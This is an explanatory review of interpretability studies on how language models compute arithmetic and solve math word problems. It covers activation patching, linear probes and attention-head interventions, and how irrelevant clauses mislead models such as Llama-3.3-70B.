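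$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right].$$

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 32 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 49 from 60% to 40%. The two fractions are 2 and 0.5, so the effect is their average, 1.25. The model would still answer 49. A component with a large effect therefore shifts the probabilities toward the source's result, but doesn't necessarily change the answer.

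Stolfo and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used six phrasings for each of the four basic operations, with fifty pairs of questions per phrasing. Patching had large effects in the first-layer MLP at the number tokens, which is unsurprising because the questions differ at those tokens. It also had large effects in two places at the last token, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. When the paired questions differed in operation instead of numbers, for example the sum of 11 and 7 versus their product, patching identified the same two places at the last token.

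This suggests that early layers process the numbers at their own token positions, attention then moves that information to the last token, and the later MLPs compute the result there. But the same pattern could appear if attention moved an already computed result to the last token.

To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters chose pairs with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries only the result should then do nothing, because the result is the same in both runs, while patching one that carries the operands should still have an effect. The effect of patching the later MLPs at the last token almost disappeared, while attention had its largest effects in much the same layers as before. This supports the account in which attention carries the operands and the MLPs produce the result.

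The table shows the percentage of the total effect of all MLPs that comes from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token. The percentages are calculated from $\log(\text{IE}+1)$ so that a few very large effects don't dominate.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Share, different results | Share, equal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8 | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 81.3 | 27.8 | 4.5 |
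| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2 | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat (LLaMA trained on arithmetic) | 85.6 | 33.5 | 7.4 |

The formula exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because when $r = r'$ it reduces to $(P^*_z - P)^2 / (2PP^*_z)$, and the square makes small effects look smaller. Stolfo and colleagues also measured changes in log probability, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

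Pythia 2.8B answered 0.9% of questions with three numbers correctly before extra training and 39.7% after it. The share of the later MLPs rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, so this part of the computation became more important as the model learned the task.

Two control tasks tested whether the later MLPs matter for any answer or specifically for arithmetic. When GPT-J completed facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, their share was 4.2%. In the other task, the model read how many Paul has of each of two items and had to say how many he has of one of them. This requires a number but no calculation, and the MLPs' share was 8.7%. Of the 400 most influential neurons in layer 19, half were the same for arithmetic in digits and in words, but only 22% to 23% were the same for arithmetic and retrieval. About 10% would be the same by chance.

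### Later tests of the arithmetic account

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar division of labor in GPT-NeoX-20B. They converted the last token's hidden state into a predicted word after every attention step and every MLP. Each operand appeared as the top prediction after some attention step in nearly half of the questions, but neither appeared among the top predictions after an MLP. The correct result appeared only in the last layers. Replacing layer 14's attention output with that from a subtraction question lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%, confirming that attention affects the answer. GPT-2 XL, which is bad at arithmetic, did not show this division.

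Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of three-number questions right because some of the numbers were often missing at the last token. In 62% of those questions, no more than one of the three numbers showed up there. That explanation is doubtful, because the model often solved two-number questions when only one number showed up. The other number must have been present in a form that the method could not read.

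Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, instead removed as much of the computation as they could while keeping the answers correct. In the first 15 layers of Llama 3 8B, they replaced each token's hidden state with an average over many questions, which erased information about the other numbers. They then let information from the other tokens reach the last token in only two layers, 15 and 16. On sums of three numbers, the reduced model still correctly answered 99.5% of the questions that the full model got right. It also worked on questions phrased in words, such as "The sum of A and B is".

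The reduced model failed on the simplest stories. In one, John has A cookies, Jane has B cookies, and the model must complete "Together they have". The full model was right 99.8% of the time, but the reduced model reproduced only 0.5% of those correct answers. In another story, where John gives Jane some of the cookies, it reproduced 2%. Both stories contain only necessary numbers, so distractors did not cause the failure. Word problems evidently rely on parts of the network that plain arithmetic does not need, so identifying the parts that do arithmetic is not enough to explain how a model solves word problems.

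### The right expression and the wrong answer

Solving a word problem requires deciding what to calculate, then calculating it. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scores these two abilities separately. "Abstract formulation" means identifying the relevant quantities and writing the expression that relates them, and "arithmetic computation" means evaluating that expression. In the paper's example, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes.

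| Setting | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The problem with its numbers | 10 |
| Arithmetic computation | "What is the value of 12 × (50/60)?" | 10 |
| Numerical abstraction | The problem with its numbers | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic abstraction | The problem with $x$ dollars and $y$ minutes | $x \times (y/60)$ |

They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a collection of one-step problems that Patel and colleagues introduced in 2021. Gaur and Saunshi had already found in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems* that a version of GPT-3 did well on SVAMP problems with letters in place of numbers.

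One SVAMP problem shows why replacing numbers with letters helps test whether a model selects the right quantities. Paco had 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones, and ate 14 sweet cookies and 9 salty ones. How many salty cookies are left? The answer is 26 − 9 = 17, which is also the number of sweet cookies at the start, so a model could get it right by copying an irrelevant number. If Paco starts with $x$ salty cookies and $y$ sweet ones, and eats $u$ salty ones, the correct answer is $x - u$, while copying the irrelevant number would give $y$.

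When they had to answer GSM8K problems directly, the models were much better at writing the expression than at evaluating it. Llama 3 8B wrote a correct symbolic expression for 45.7% of the problems, Qwen2.5 7B for 61.5% and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. The next table shows how many percentage points each score rose when the models could write out their reasoning.

| Model | Original | Arithmetic computation | Numerical abstraction | Symbolic abstraction |
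|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5 | 60.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.4 | 51.2 | 21.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.7 | 58.2 | 11.6 | 1.3 |

No score can exceed 100%, so the gains also limit how high the scores without written reasoning can be. Qwen2.5 32B gained 59.7 points on the original problems, so it answered at most 40.3% of them correctly without written reasoning. For at least 36% of the problems, it therefore gave the right expression when asked for one but the wrong number when asked for a number. The minimum is 30% for Qwen2.5 7B and 10% for Llama 3 8B. So a model can choose the right quantities and operations and still give a wrong final answer. Paco's problem has the opposite risk, because a model can reach the right answer there after choosing wrongly.

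Cheng and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly helps models compute and does little to help them formulate the expression to compute. The evidence for the first part is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Even without written reasoning, a model can build a long expression one token at a time, which is already a little like writing out the reasoning, whereas it has to produce a number almost at once.

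The symbolic score also seems to understate how well the models formulate problems. With written reasoning, Llama 3 8B solved at least 64.8% of the original problems but wrote correct symbolic expressions for only 56.7%. A solver normally needs the right relationships to reach the right number, so using letters instead of numbers probably made the task harder. Cheng and colleagues note that the models may have seen some of the original problems in training, which could also explain their high scores on them. Scoring errors are a smaller concern, because GPT-4o mini, which judged the symbolic expressions, agreed with human judgments in 94% of 120 cases.

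On SVAMP, which includes problems with distractors, formulation scores were again higher than scores on the original problems, but by less. Even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well at computation, often better than at formulation. Evaluating 26 − 9 is easy, so deciding to write it becomes the harder part. SVAMP problems also have fewer steps than GSM8K problems, so these results don't show that the distractors made formulation harder. Comparing SVAMP problems of the same length with and without distractors would test that.

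Cheng and colleagues suggest that the drops in accuracy on altered problems, including those that Shi and Mirzadeh and their colleagues reported, may come mainly from arithmetic errors. This is unlikely for the distractor experiments, because the models usually wrote out their reasoning, which helps with arithmetic. o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis correctly, but it should not have subtracted them. Yang and colleagues' small model also selected the wrong quantities far more often than it miscalculated.

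Formulation also seems to be the main difficulty in harder problems. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) rewrote problems from AIME and another competition collection as realistic scenarios and tested 61 models. Average accuracy fell by 13 points even when the rewriting did not make the reasoning more complex. Most errors came from formulating the problem incorrectly, and formulation was worse when the original problem was harder. The finding that computation is the bottleneck therefore applies to school problems answered without written reasoning, not to mathematical problem solving in general.

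### Moving an operation from one problem to another

A model that can write an expression when asked might still use some shortcut when asked for a number. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models select an operation before computing the result. They generated 3,600 simple problems from 1,200 templates and examined the internals of Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Most templates come in pairs that differ in a few words. For example, someone with some apples gets more in one template and gives some away in the other.

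They first located the important layers with pairs that have the same numbers but different operations, such as 5 + 3 and 5 − 3. Let $D$ be the model's score for the source's answer, 8, minus its score for the target's answer, 2. The patching effect of a component is

$$e = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not move the target run toward the source's answer, and an effect of 1 means it moved the run all the way. In Llama 3 8B, the effects began to rise at about layer 13. In pairs with the same operation but different numbers, the operands reached the last token in layers 15 and 16, and the MLP in layer 18 contributed most to the result. Layers 15 and 16 are also the two that Mamidanna and colleagues could not remove from the same model's arithmetic.

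The main test uses a source and a target that differ in both numbers and operation. In the source, the answer is 5 + 3 = 8, and in the target it is 11 − 7 = 4. The experimenters copy the last token's state from one layer of the source run into the target run and let the model continue. As in the pen problem, using different numbers in the two runs shows what the patch carried:

| Layer copied | What the state should contain | What happened to the answers |
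|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition, but not yet the numbers | 18, which is 11 + 7, became more likely |
| 15–16 | Addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 18 became less likely again, and 8 more likely |
| 18 | The source's calculation | 8 became almost certain |

18 is the informative answer because it is correct for neither problem. The most natural explanation is that the state at layers 13 and 14 carried "add" and later layers applied it to the target's own numbers. Cheng and colleagues call this account "abstract-then-compute".

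They then used a source problem with no numbers, whose answer is $x - y$. The target's answer was 5 + 3 = 8. Patching made 2, the result of 5 − 3, more likely, and around layer 15 it overtook 8 as the model's answer. This also worked when the two problems told unrelated stories, and when the source called for multiplication or division. The first token of the source's own answer is "$x$", so the middle layers must have contained the operation before the model was due to write the minus sign.

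The Qwen2.5 models gave similar results, with the operation appearing around layers 18 to 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layers 29 to 32 in the 14-billion-parameter model. At least one printed pair of templates is mislabeled, since it counts saving photos to a disk as addition to its free space and extra cloud storage as subtraction. But mislabeled pairs would usually make the transfer of an operation look weaker, so they are unlikely to have created the effect.

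The evidence that these models represent the operation and use it is therefore good for one-step problems but more limited for longer ones. Llama 3 8B answered only 16.5% of the two-step problems correctly without written reasoning, so the experimenters patched only the Qwen models on those problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* later extended the account to multi-step problems with written reasoning.

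### Finding the operands is not the same as selecting them

In the printed examples of the patching problems, every number is necessary, so the model never has to decide which numbers to use. Once it has chosen to subtract, it only has to take the second number from the first. A state that carried the rule "subtract the second number from the first" would pass both main patching tests, but it would fail on the problem about Paco's cookies, where the second number in the text is the number of sweet cookies.

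Mamidanna and colleagues found attention patterns that raise the same doubt. When Llama 3 8B added three numbers, one attention head in layers 15 and 16 focused on the first number, another on the second and another on the third. Heads that find numbers by position are enough for plain sums. To solve a problem with a distractor, the model has to attend to the necessary numbers wherever they occur, or cancel the distractor's influence afterwards. Locating the layers in which operands reach the last token does not show which of these the model does, if either.

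GSM8K can't settle this either, because Cheng and colleagues describe its problems as having no distractors. One of their examples is a partial exception, because it asks how much water is in "the remaining 24 liters" of a mixed drink and the solver doesn't need the 24 to find the answer. SVAMP does contain distractors, so a correct expression for Paco's problem is evidence that a model selected the right quantities. But that evidence comes from the model's output, and the patching experiments, which test the model's internal computation, used the other set of problems.

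The control task about Paul is the closest either study comes to patching a selection. If Paul has 4 apples and 9 pens, the question might be about the apples in the source and the pens in the target, so the two runs differ only in which number is needed. GPT-J answered 86.7% of these questions correctly. Patching had its largest effect at the tokens of the named item and a smaller one at the end of the prompt, in layers 14 to 20.

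Stolfo and colleagues designed this task to show that the later MLPs matter less when there is nothing to calculate, and it works for that purpose. It is less conclusive as a test of selection because the source and the target contain the same two numbers. A patch at the last token that changes the answer from 9 to 4 may have carried either "apples" or the number 4.

Using different numbers in the source and target problems, as Cheng and colleagues did for operations, would show whether a patch transfers the choice of quantities or the finished answer. The source could be Paco's problem, whose answer is 17 salty cookies. In the target, Paco could start with 30 salty and 20 sweet cookies and eat 5 salty and 6 sweet ones, and the question could be how many sweet cookies are left, which is 14. Both problems require subtraction, so transferring only the operation would leave the answer at 14.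 If the patch transferred the finished answer, the model would answer 17. An answer of 25, the number of salty cookies left in the target, would show that the patch had changed which quantities the model selected.

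## Where an irrelevant clause misleads a 70-billion-parameter model

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it makes mistakes like subtracting the five small kiwis. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers. They conclude that the model solves word problems in four stages and that a misleading clause corrupts one of them, the choice of operations. Their experiments provide fairly good evidence of which layers are involved when the clause affects the solution, but they don't show whether the model contains the information that the clause is irrelevant.

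### The four stages

Qu and Gomes explain the stages with a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes every day.

| Stage | What the solver has at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Schema Abstraction | The relations without the story: out of *x* items, *y* and *z* go to other uses, and the rest sell for *u* each |
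| Operation Planning | (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u* |
| Operand Binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Computation | 18 |

This account divides the "abstract" half of abstract-then-compute, which Cheng and colleagues tested on short problems without written reasoning. Operation Planning matters most for necessary quantities because the plan determines which quantities the answer uses. In the kiwi problem, the correct plan adds the kiwis picked over three days, and the faulty plan also subtracts the small ones. But a solver could get the faulty result in other ways, for example by misreading the clause during Schema Abstraction.

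### Evidence for the boundaries

Qu and Gomes recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer, at every layer, for 1,200 problems that Llama solved without written reasoning. These were easy problems for the model, since it solves only 24% of the collection that way. The problems all came from *GSM-Symbolic* templates, so Qu and Gomes could compare two versions of Janet's problem with different numbers, or compare Janet's problem with one about something else.

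At each layer, they measured how similar the hidden states were for pairs of problems from the same template and from different templates. They also trained linear probes to detect words from the story, operators, the numbers used in the calculation, and the correct answer. They tested each probe on templates it had not been trained on. The probe scores below are accuracies, with chance at about 0.5.

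| Layer | Similarity between hidden states | Probes | Stage that ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Drops between templates only | Story words fall from 0.78 to 0.53; operators become easier to detect | Schema Abstraction |
| 36 | Drops between templates only | No clear change | Operation Planning |
| 40 | Drops within templates too | Numbers jump from chance to 0.77 | Operand Binding |
| 80 | Drops both within and between templates | The correct answer, at chance in layer 40, reaches 0.93 | Computation |

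Something that distinguishes one template from another changes at the layer 36 boundary, but Qu and Gomes had no label for training a probe to identify it, because a problem has many equivalent plans. For example, the model might plan Janet's earnings as (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 or as 16 × 2 − 7 × 2. The evidence for Operation Planning as a separate stage therefore has to come from patching.

The boundary at layer 80 is the least informative, because the model must have its answer by the last layer. The loss of story words at layer 22 is also easy to overinterpret, because it happens at the final token. The story's own tokens may still carry those words, and later layers can draw on them. This matters for distractors, because a solver must understand the clause's subject to recognize that small kiwis are still kiwis.

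The probes showed a similar pattern on SVAMP at the same layers. SVAMP contains distractors, so it could be used to test whether unneeded numbers reach the final token at layer 40 along with the necessary ones. Qu and Gomes instead tested whether a probe could distinguish a problem's numbers from those in other versions of the problem.

### Two experiments on planning

The patching experiments compare a problem with a longer version that needs one more operation. For Janet, the longer version might add that she gives 2 eggs to a neighbor, which makes the answer (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14. Extra length could affect the hidden states, so Qu and Gomes padded each shorter problem with a clause of equal length that requires no calculation. In Janet's problem, the padding might be that the neighbor likes the ducks, which leaves the answer at 18. They used 3,763 pairs in which the model solved both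 problems.

In the first experiment, they ran the model on the longer problem, replaced the hidden states of all the problem's tokens at one layer with those from the padded problem, and let the model write its own solution. They then measured the log-probability $\ell$ of the longer problem's answer, here 14. The *normalized patching effect* is

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{longer}}}{\ell_{\text{padded}} - \ell_{\text{longer}}}.$$

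Suppose the log-probability of 14 is −0.1 on the longer problem (a probability of about 90%) and −8.1 on the padded one (0.03%). If patching lowers the log-probability on the longer problem to −8.1, then $\rho = (-8.1 + 0.1)/(-8.1 + 0.1) = 1$, and the model treats the longer problem just like the padded one. If patching lowers it only to −1.78, then $\rho = -1.68/-8 = 0.21$.

In Llama, $\rho$ was 1.00 for patches before layer 22 and fell to 0.21 at layer 36. By that layer, the tokens of the written solution had already received most of the relevant information about the extra operation from the problem, so replacing the problem's states came too late to have its full effect. A $\rho$ of 0.21 can still be a large effect. In the example, it corresponds to a drop in the probability of 14 from 90% to 17%.

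The second experiment gives the model the same solution to both problems, but the solution is correct only for the padded one. For Janet, it would be 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The model should then give its answer on the padded problem but keep writing on the longer one, because the solution has left out the neighbor's eggs. Qu and Gomes copied the hidden state of the solution's last token from the padded run into the longer run and measured the probability of the marker that comes right before the final answer.

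This time, $\rho$ measures how ready the model is to answer. It rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36, so a patch at layer 36 made the model nearly as ready to answer as it was on the padded problem. Patching only the attention output had its largest effect in the same layers, which suggests that attention brings in the information that produces the change.

Qu and Gomes conclude that the model has formed its operation plan by layer 36. The second experiment supports the narrower claim that the hidden state at that layer carries information about whether the solution is complete. A plan would also contain the missing step, subtracting the neighbor's eggs. To test for that, an experimenter could copy the state from a third problem in which Janet buys 2 eggs and check whether the model goes on to add them.

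The padding contains no digits, whereas a clause that requires an extra step usually includes a number, so the two problems can differ in a number as well as an operation. However, the number is unlikely to explain the first result. When Qu and Gomes patched between versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers, $\rho$ was still 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40. If the missing number had caused the first result, that effect should also have lasted until about layer 40.

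### When the misleading clause takes effect

Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes made new ones. For each template, they had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 propose three clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. The researchers chose one and used a program to fit it to the names and numbers of each version. They also wrote a neutral filler clause with the same number. For the kiwi problem, the filler might be that Oliver lives in house number 5. With written reasoning, Llama solved 95.0% of the problems without an added clause and 78.0% with the NoOp clause.

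They then took 346 pairs where the model solved the filler version but not the NoOp version, and copied the hidden states from the filler problem into the NoOp run. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the correct answer ($\rho = 1.00$). By layer 36, it had almost no effect ($\rho = 0.10$). The effect fell across the same layers as in the first planning experiment. A filler clause without digits gave a similar curve.

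Qu and Gomes infer that the mistake is a corrupted operation plan, not a Schema Abstraction or Operand Binding error. The experiment is evidence against a later error, because most of the damage is done by layer 36 and numbers reach the final token at layer 40. But it cannot rule out an earlier one. Suppose the clause's tokens already wrongly encode at layer 10 that the small kiwis must be subtracted. Replacing those tokens' states with the filler's at layer 15 would erase the error and restore the correct answer. Patching would stop working only after later tokens had used the wrong information, between layers 22 and 36, so the curve would look the same.

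The experiment therefore shows when the clause's influence passes from the problem to the rest of the computation. This limits how late the mistake can arise, but not how early.

### Finding the attention heads

Qu and Gomes then looked for the attention heads that carry the clause's influence. They collected 720 wrong solutions in which the model had brought in the distractor's number. In each one, they found the first sentence containing that number and took the sentence's first token, $t$. They then calculated how much each head $h$, by drawing on the clause, had directly raised or lowered the model's score for $t$:

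$$\text{DLA}_h = \sum_{p \in C} a_h(p)\, w_h(p,t).$$

DLA stands for direct logit attribution. $C$ is the set of tokens in the clause, $a_h(p)$ is the head's attention to token $p$ just before the model writes $t$, and $w_h(p,t)$ is how much the information from $p$ changes the score for $t$ per unit of attention. A head with a positive total makes the model more likely to begin the sentence about the distractor.

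In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads had totals above 0.0001 and 134 had totals below −0.0001. Qu and Gomes call these *pro-engagement* and *anti-engagement* heads. The 297 heads make up a third of the 896 in those layers, since a Llama 3 model of this size has 64 heads per layer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Qu and Gomes nevertheless describe them as a compact set. About 350 more heads pass the same threshold after layer 36, but Qu and Gomes left them out because they attribute that activity to the later stages.

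The choice of $t$ also makes the scores hard to interpret. If the sentence starts "However, five of the kiwis were small", then $t$ is "However", and the score measures how strongly a head favors that word. The model could also start with "However" to explain that the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Because $t$ comes before the calculation, the score may not show whether a head favors subtracting the five.

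### Switching the heads off and doubling their output

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Qu and Gomes scaled the heads' output while the model read each problem and wrote its solution. They multiplied the output by 0, which switches the heads off, on 4,752 ordinary problems that the model had solved, and by 2 on NoOp problems that it had failed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case.

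| Heads changed in Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary problems, heads off | Failed NoOp problems, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 134 anti-engagement | 47 | 51 |
| 163 pro-engagement | 6 | 33 |
| All 297 | 2 | 45 |
| Random heads from other layers | 98 | 19 |

In the best result, which Qu and Gomes describe as recovering 0.51 of NoOp failures, doubling the anti-engagement heads let the model solve 51% of the problems it had previously failed, averaged over templates. Doubling a similar number of random heads rescued 19%, so the choice of heads accounts for about 32 percentage points. The model also fails on 5% of the problems without the irrelevant clause and 22% with it, so nearly a quarter of the failures might have occurred anyway.

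The figure does not show how much the intervention would raise overall accuracy on NoOp problems. If doubling the heads corrected half of the failures and made no correct answers wrong, accuracy would rise from 78% to about 89%. But Qu and Gomes do not report testing the doubling on problems the model already solved. If it made one in seven of those answers wrong, the gain would disappear.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, on distractor problems from Shi and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues. In about ten heads per model, or 1% of the total, they stopped the last token from drawing on the added context. This recovered 57% to 59% of the accuracy lost to the distractors. The figure is close to Qu and Gomes's 0.51, but unlike theirs, it compares overall accuracy with and without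 the intervention, so every newly broken answer lowers it. However, the experimenter has to specify which tokens to block, so the method does not show that the model can pick out the distractor itself.

### The controls

Qu and Gomes drew their random heads from outside layers 23 to 36, so their experiment doesn't show whether the choice of heads within those layers mattered. Switching off a random third of the heads in the same layers might also ruin the model's solutions. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, recommends drawing control heads from the same layers as the chosen ones and measuring the effect on examples not used to choose them. In GPT-2, five chosen heads passed both tests easily on a copying task, but a larger run gave no clear evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

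Huang also notes that switching a head off produces internal states that never occurred in training. Some of the damage may come from these unfamiliar states rather than from the loss of a specific function. This is a greater concern when 297 heads are switched off than when five are.

Qu and Gomes partly address the worry about general damage by examining the errors. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, classified 60 failed solutions for each set of heads. In 91% of the failures with all 297 engagement heads off, the model read the problem correctly but used wrong operations or left some out, compared with 10% for random heads. In one problem, a bank of fog advances 3 miles every 398 minutes, and the solver must find how long it takes to cover a city 42 miles wide. With random heads off, the model planned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570 minutes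 instead of 5,572. With the engagement heads off, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied it by 42, and answered 398.

These results make it likely that the model needs some of the heads in layers 23 to 36 to choose operations. They also show that these heads are not specialized for filtering distractors, because switching them off makes the model fail on problems without an added distractor. The model needs even the anti-engagement heads, which seem to work against the distractor, to solve about half of the ordinary problems.

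Another result fits poorly with the idea that the two groups of heads compete over the distractor. Doubling the pro-engagement heads corrected 33% of the failures, when it should have made the model more likely to use the misleading number. Qu and Gomes explain that the score covers only a head's direct effect through the clause, whereas doubling changes everything the head does. This is a good explanation, but it applies equally to the anti-engagement heads. Doubling those may help by strengthening what they draw from the rest of the problem rather than by suppressing the clause.

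Kukreja and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller models. The heads they selected promoted words from the irrelevant context, but support for the correct answer fell mainly because the same heads contributed less from the question. If distractors affect Llama-3.3-70B in the same way, strengthening either group could help by restoring the contribution from the necessary parts of the problem.

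### Does the model represent the clause as irrelevant?

A model can avoid a misleading clause without encoding that the clause is irrelevant. For example, it might have learned which phrases usually call for an operation, and so form a plan that doesn't use the clause. Qu and Gomes's results are consistent with this explanation. They are equally consistent with a model that classifies each clause as relevant or irrelevant and plans accordingly, but whose classification is sometimes wrong or too weak to affect the plan.

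None of Qu and Gomes's probes on math problems tests for relevance. Their closest test uses PhantomWiki, a collection of questions about family relations in invented biographies. To find somebody's mother's husband, for example, the model must first identify the mother. They trained a linear probe to tell the names of such intermediate people from other names in the same article. Its accuracy was at chance until layer 38, rose to 0.59 at layer 39, and reached only 0.66 by the last layer. The probe could therefore read only a little information about which names were needed, and only after the layers in which the model supposedly makes its plan.

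The anti-engagement heads draw on the irrelevant clause and make a sentence about it less likely, which could mean they detect that it is irrelevant. Calculating the same scores for clauses the model has to use, such as the one about the neighbor's eggs, would test this. If the same heads also make sentences about those clauses less likely, they don't distinguish irrelevant clauses from relevant ones. Doubling the heads on such problems would provide a second test, because a model that had merely become less likely to use any added clause would leave out a necessary quantity.

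*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical questions, shows why this control matters. The researchers added a sentence that hints at one of the answer options, such as a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers when one option is "teardrop cells". They then switched off attention heads that earlier work had linked to distraction. When the sentence hinted at a wrong option, this raised average accuracy across four models from 40.8% to 58.8%. When it hinted at the correct option, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models were avoiding whichever option the sentence hinted at, rather than ignoring the sentence. Blocking all attention to the sentence gave about 65% in both cases, as expected if the sentence no longer had any influence.

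This result also qualifies earlier evidence for heads that specialize in distraction. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and greatly reduced its tendency, when completing facts about capital cities, to favor words it had just read. Its accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by no more than about 3 points. Switching off these heads does far less damage to other tasks than switching off Qu and Gomes's, but that does not show that they respond to irrelevance, because they may promote recent words whether or not those words are relevant.

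Hong and colleagues found evidence that models hold information about which sentence doesn't belong. They compared each sentence's hidden states with those of the rest of the case. When a model got a question wrong because of the distractor, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence 78% to 93% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. In one written solution, Llama-3.1-8B called the parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue and gave the wrong answer.

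The finding may not apply to NoOp clauses, because small kiwis fit into a story about picking kiwis, while a parrot is out of place in a medical case. Hong and colleagues also ran the model on the sentence and the rest of the case separately, so their measure does not show that the model compares the two while answering. For math problems, the best test would combine the two approaches. A probe would have to distinguish necessary from irrelevant clauses that contain the same number and sound equally relevant, and altering the direction the probe uses would have to change whether the model includes the number in its calculation.

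### Replications on Gemma and Qwen

Qu and Gomes repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 48. The drops in similarity occurred in the same order, with Operation Planning ending at layer 27 in Gemma and layer 31 in Qwen. The clause's influence again moved out of the problem's tokens in the layers before that boundary. The scaling experiments gave less consistent results, shown here as percentages of correct answers.

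| Model and heads changed | Ordinary problems, heads off | Failed NoOp problems, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: 74 anti-engagement | 27 | 31 |
| Gemma: 134 pro-engagement | 0 | 37 |
| Gemma: random | 82 | 22 |
| Qwen: 122 anti-engagement | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen: 118 pro-engagement | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen: random | 91 | 21 |

Switching off either group of heads severely impairs both models, so this part of the account replicates well. But pro-engagement heads matter most for ordinary problems in Llama and Gemma, while anti-engagement heads matter most in Qwen. In Gemma, doubling the pro-engagement heads rescues more failures than doubling the anti-engagement heads, the reverse of the result in Llama. A head's score therefore doesn't reliably predict what it contributes.

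The rescue effect is also doubtful outside Llama. Qwen's gains over random heads are 3 and 5 points, well within the margin of error. Gemma's largest gain, 15 points, is only slightly larger than the combined uncertainty of the two figures. Qu and Gomes count these results as a successful replication because every group did better than random heads, but almost all the evidence that doubling the chosen heads helps comes from Llama-3.3-70B.

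An intervention can fail to correct an error even when researchers have located the error correctly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions whose only mistake was a wrong plus or minus sign. In five models, they traced the sign to the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a single direction from the hidden states corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B's calculus solutions, but almost none in Phi-4, where about fifteen layers contributed to the sign. Qwen's weak response to doubling therefore does not refute the claim that Operation Planning is where the clause misleads the model, but it means that patching is the only evidence for that claim in Qwen.

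### Errors without a distractor

In *Fragile Reasoning*, which Qu and Gomes cite as concurrent with their study, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) found much larger differences between models. They changed the names in GSM8K problems or reworded the numbers, such as by replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". Across 677 pairs, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B went from a correct to an incorrect answer in 29% to 45% of cases. The edits add no distractor and keep every necessary quantity, so these errors don't come from failing to ignore irrelevant information.

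Han and colleagues took 60 such errors per model and copied hidden states from the original problem into the edited one, one layer at a time. This patching corrected 43 of the 60 errors in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They call Llama's errors *localized* and Mistral's *distributed*. They call Qwen's *entangled*, meaning that patching rarely helps and that switching off MLPs corrects more errors than switching off attention. Their best repair for Llama and Mistral was steering, which corrected 12.2% of the errors in Llama, 5.2% in Mistral and 7.2% in Qwen.

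These results may differ from Qu and Gomes's finding that Qwen and Llama show the same pattern because the two studies used different methods. Qu and Gomes replaced the states of every token in the problem, which is almost certain to work in the early layers because it amounts to replacing the problem. Han and colleagues replaced only the tokens that differed between the two versions. Replacing those tokens should still undo a simple name change if it's done in an early enough layer, so the complete failure in Qwen may partly reflect how they matched up the tokens, since rewording "$5" as "5 dollars" can shift the position of everything after it.

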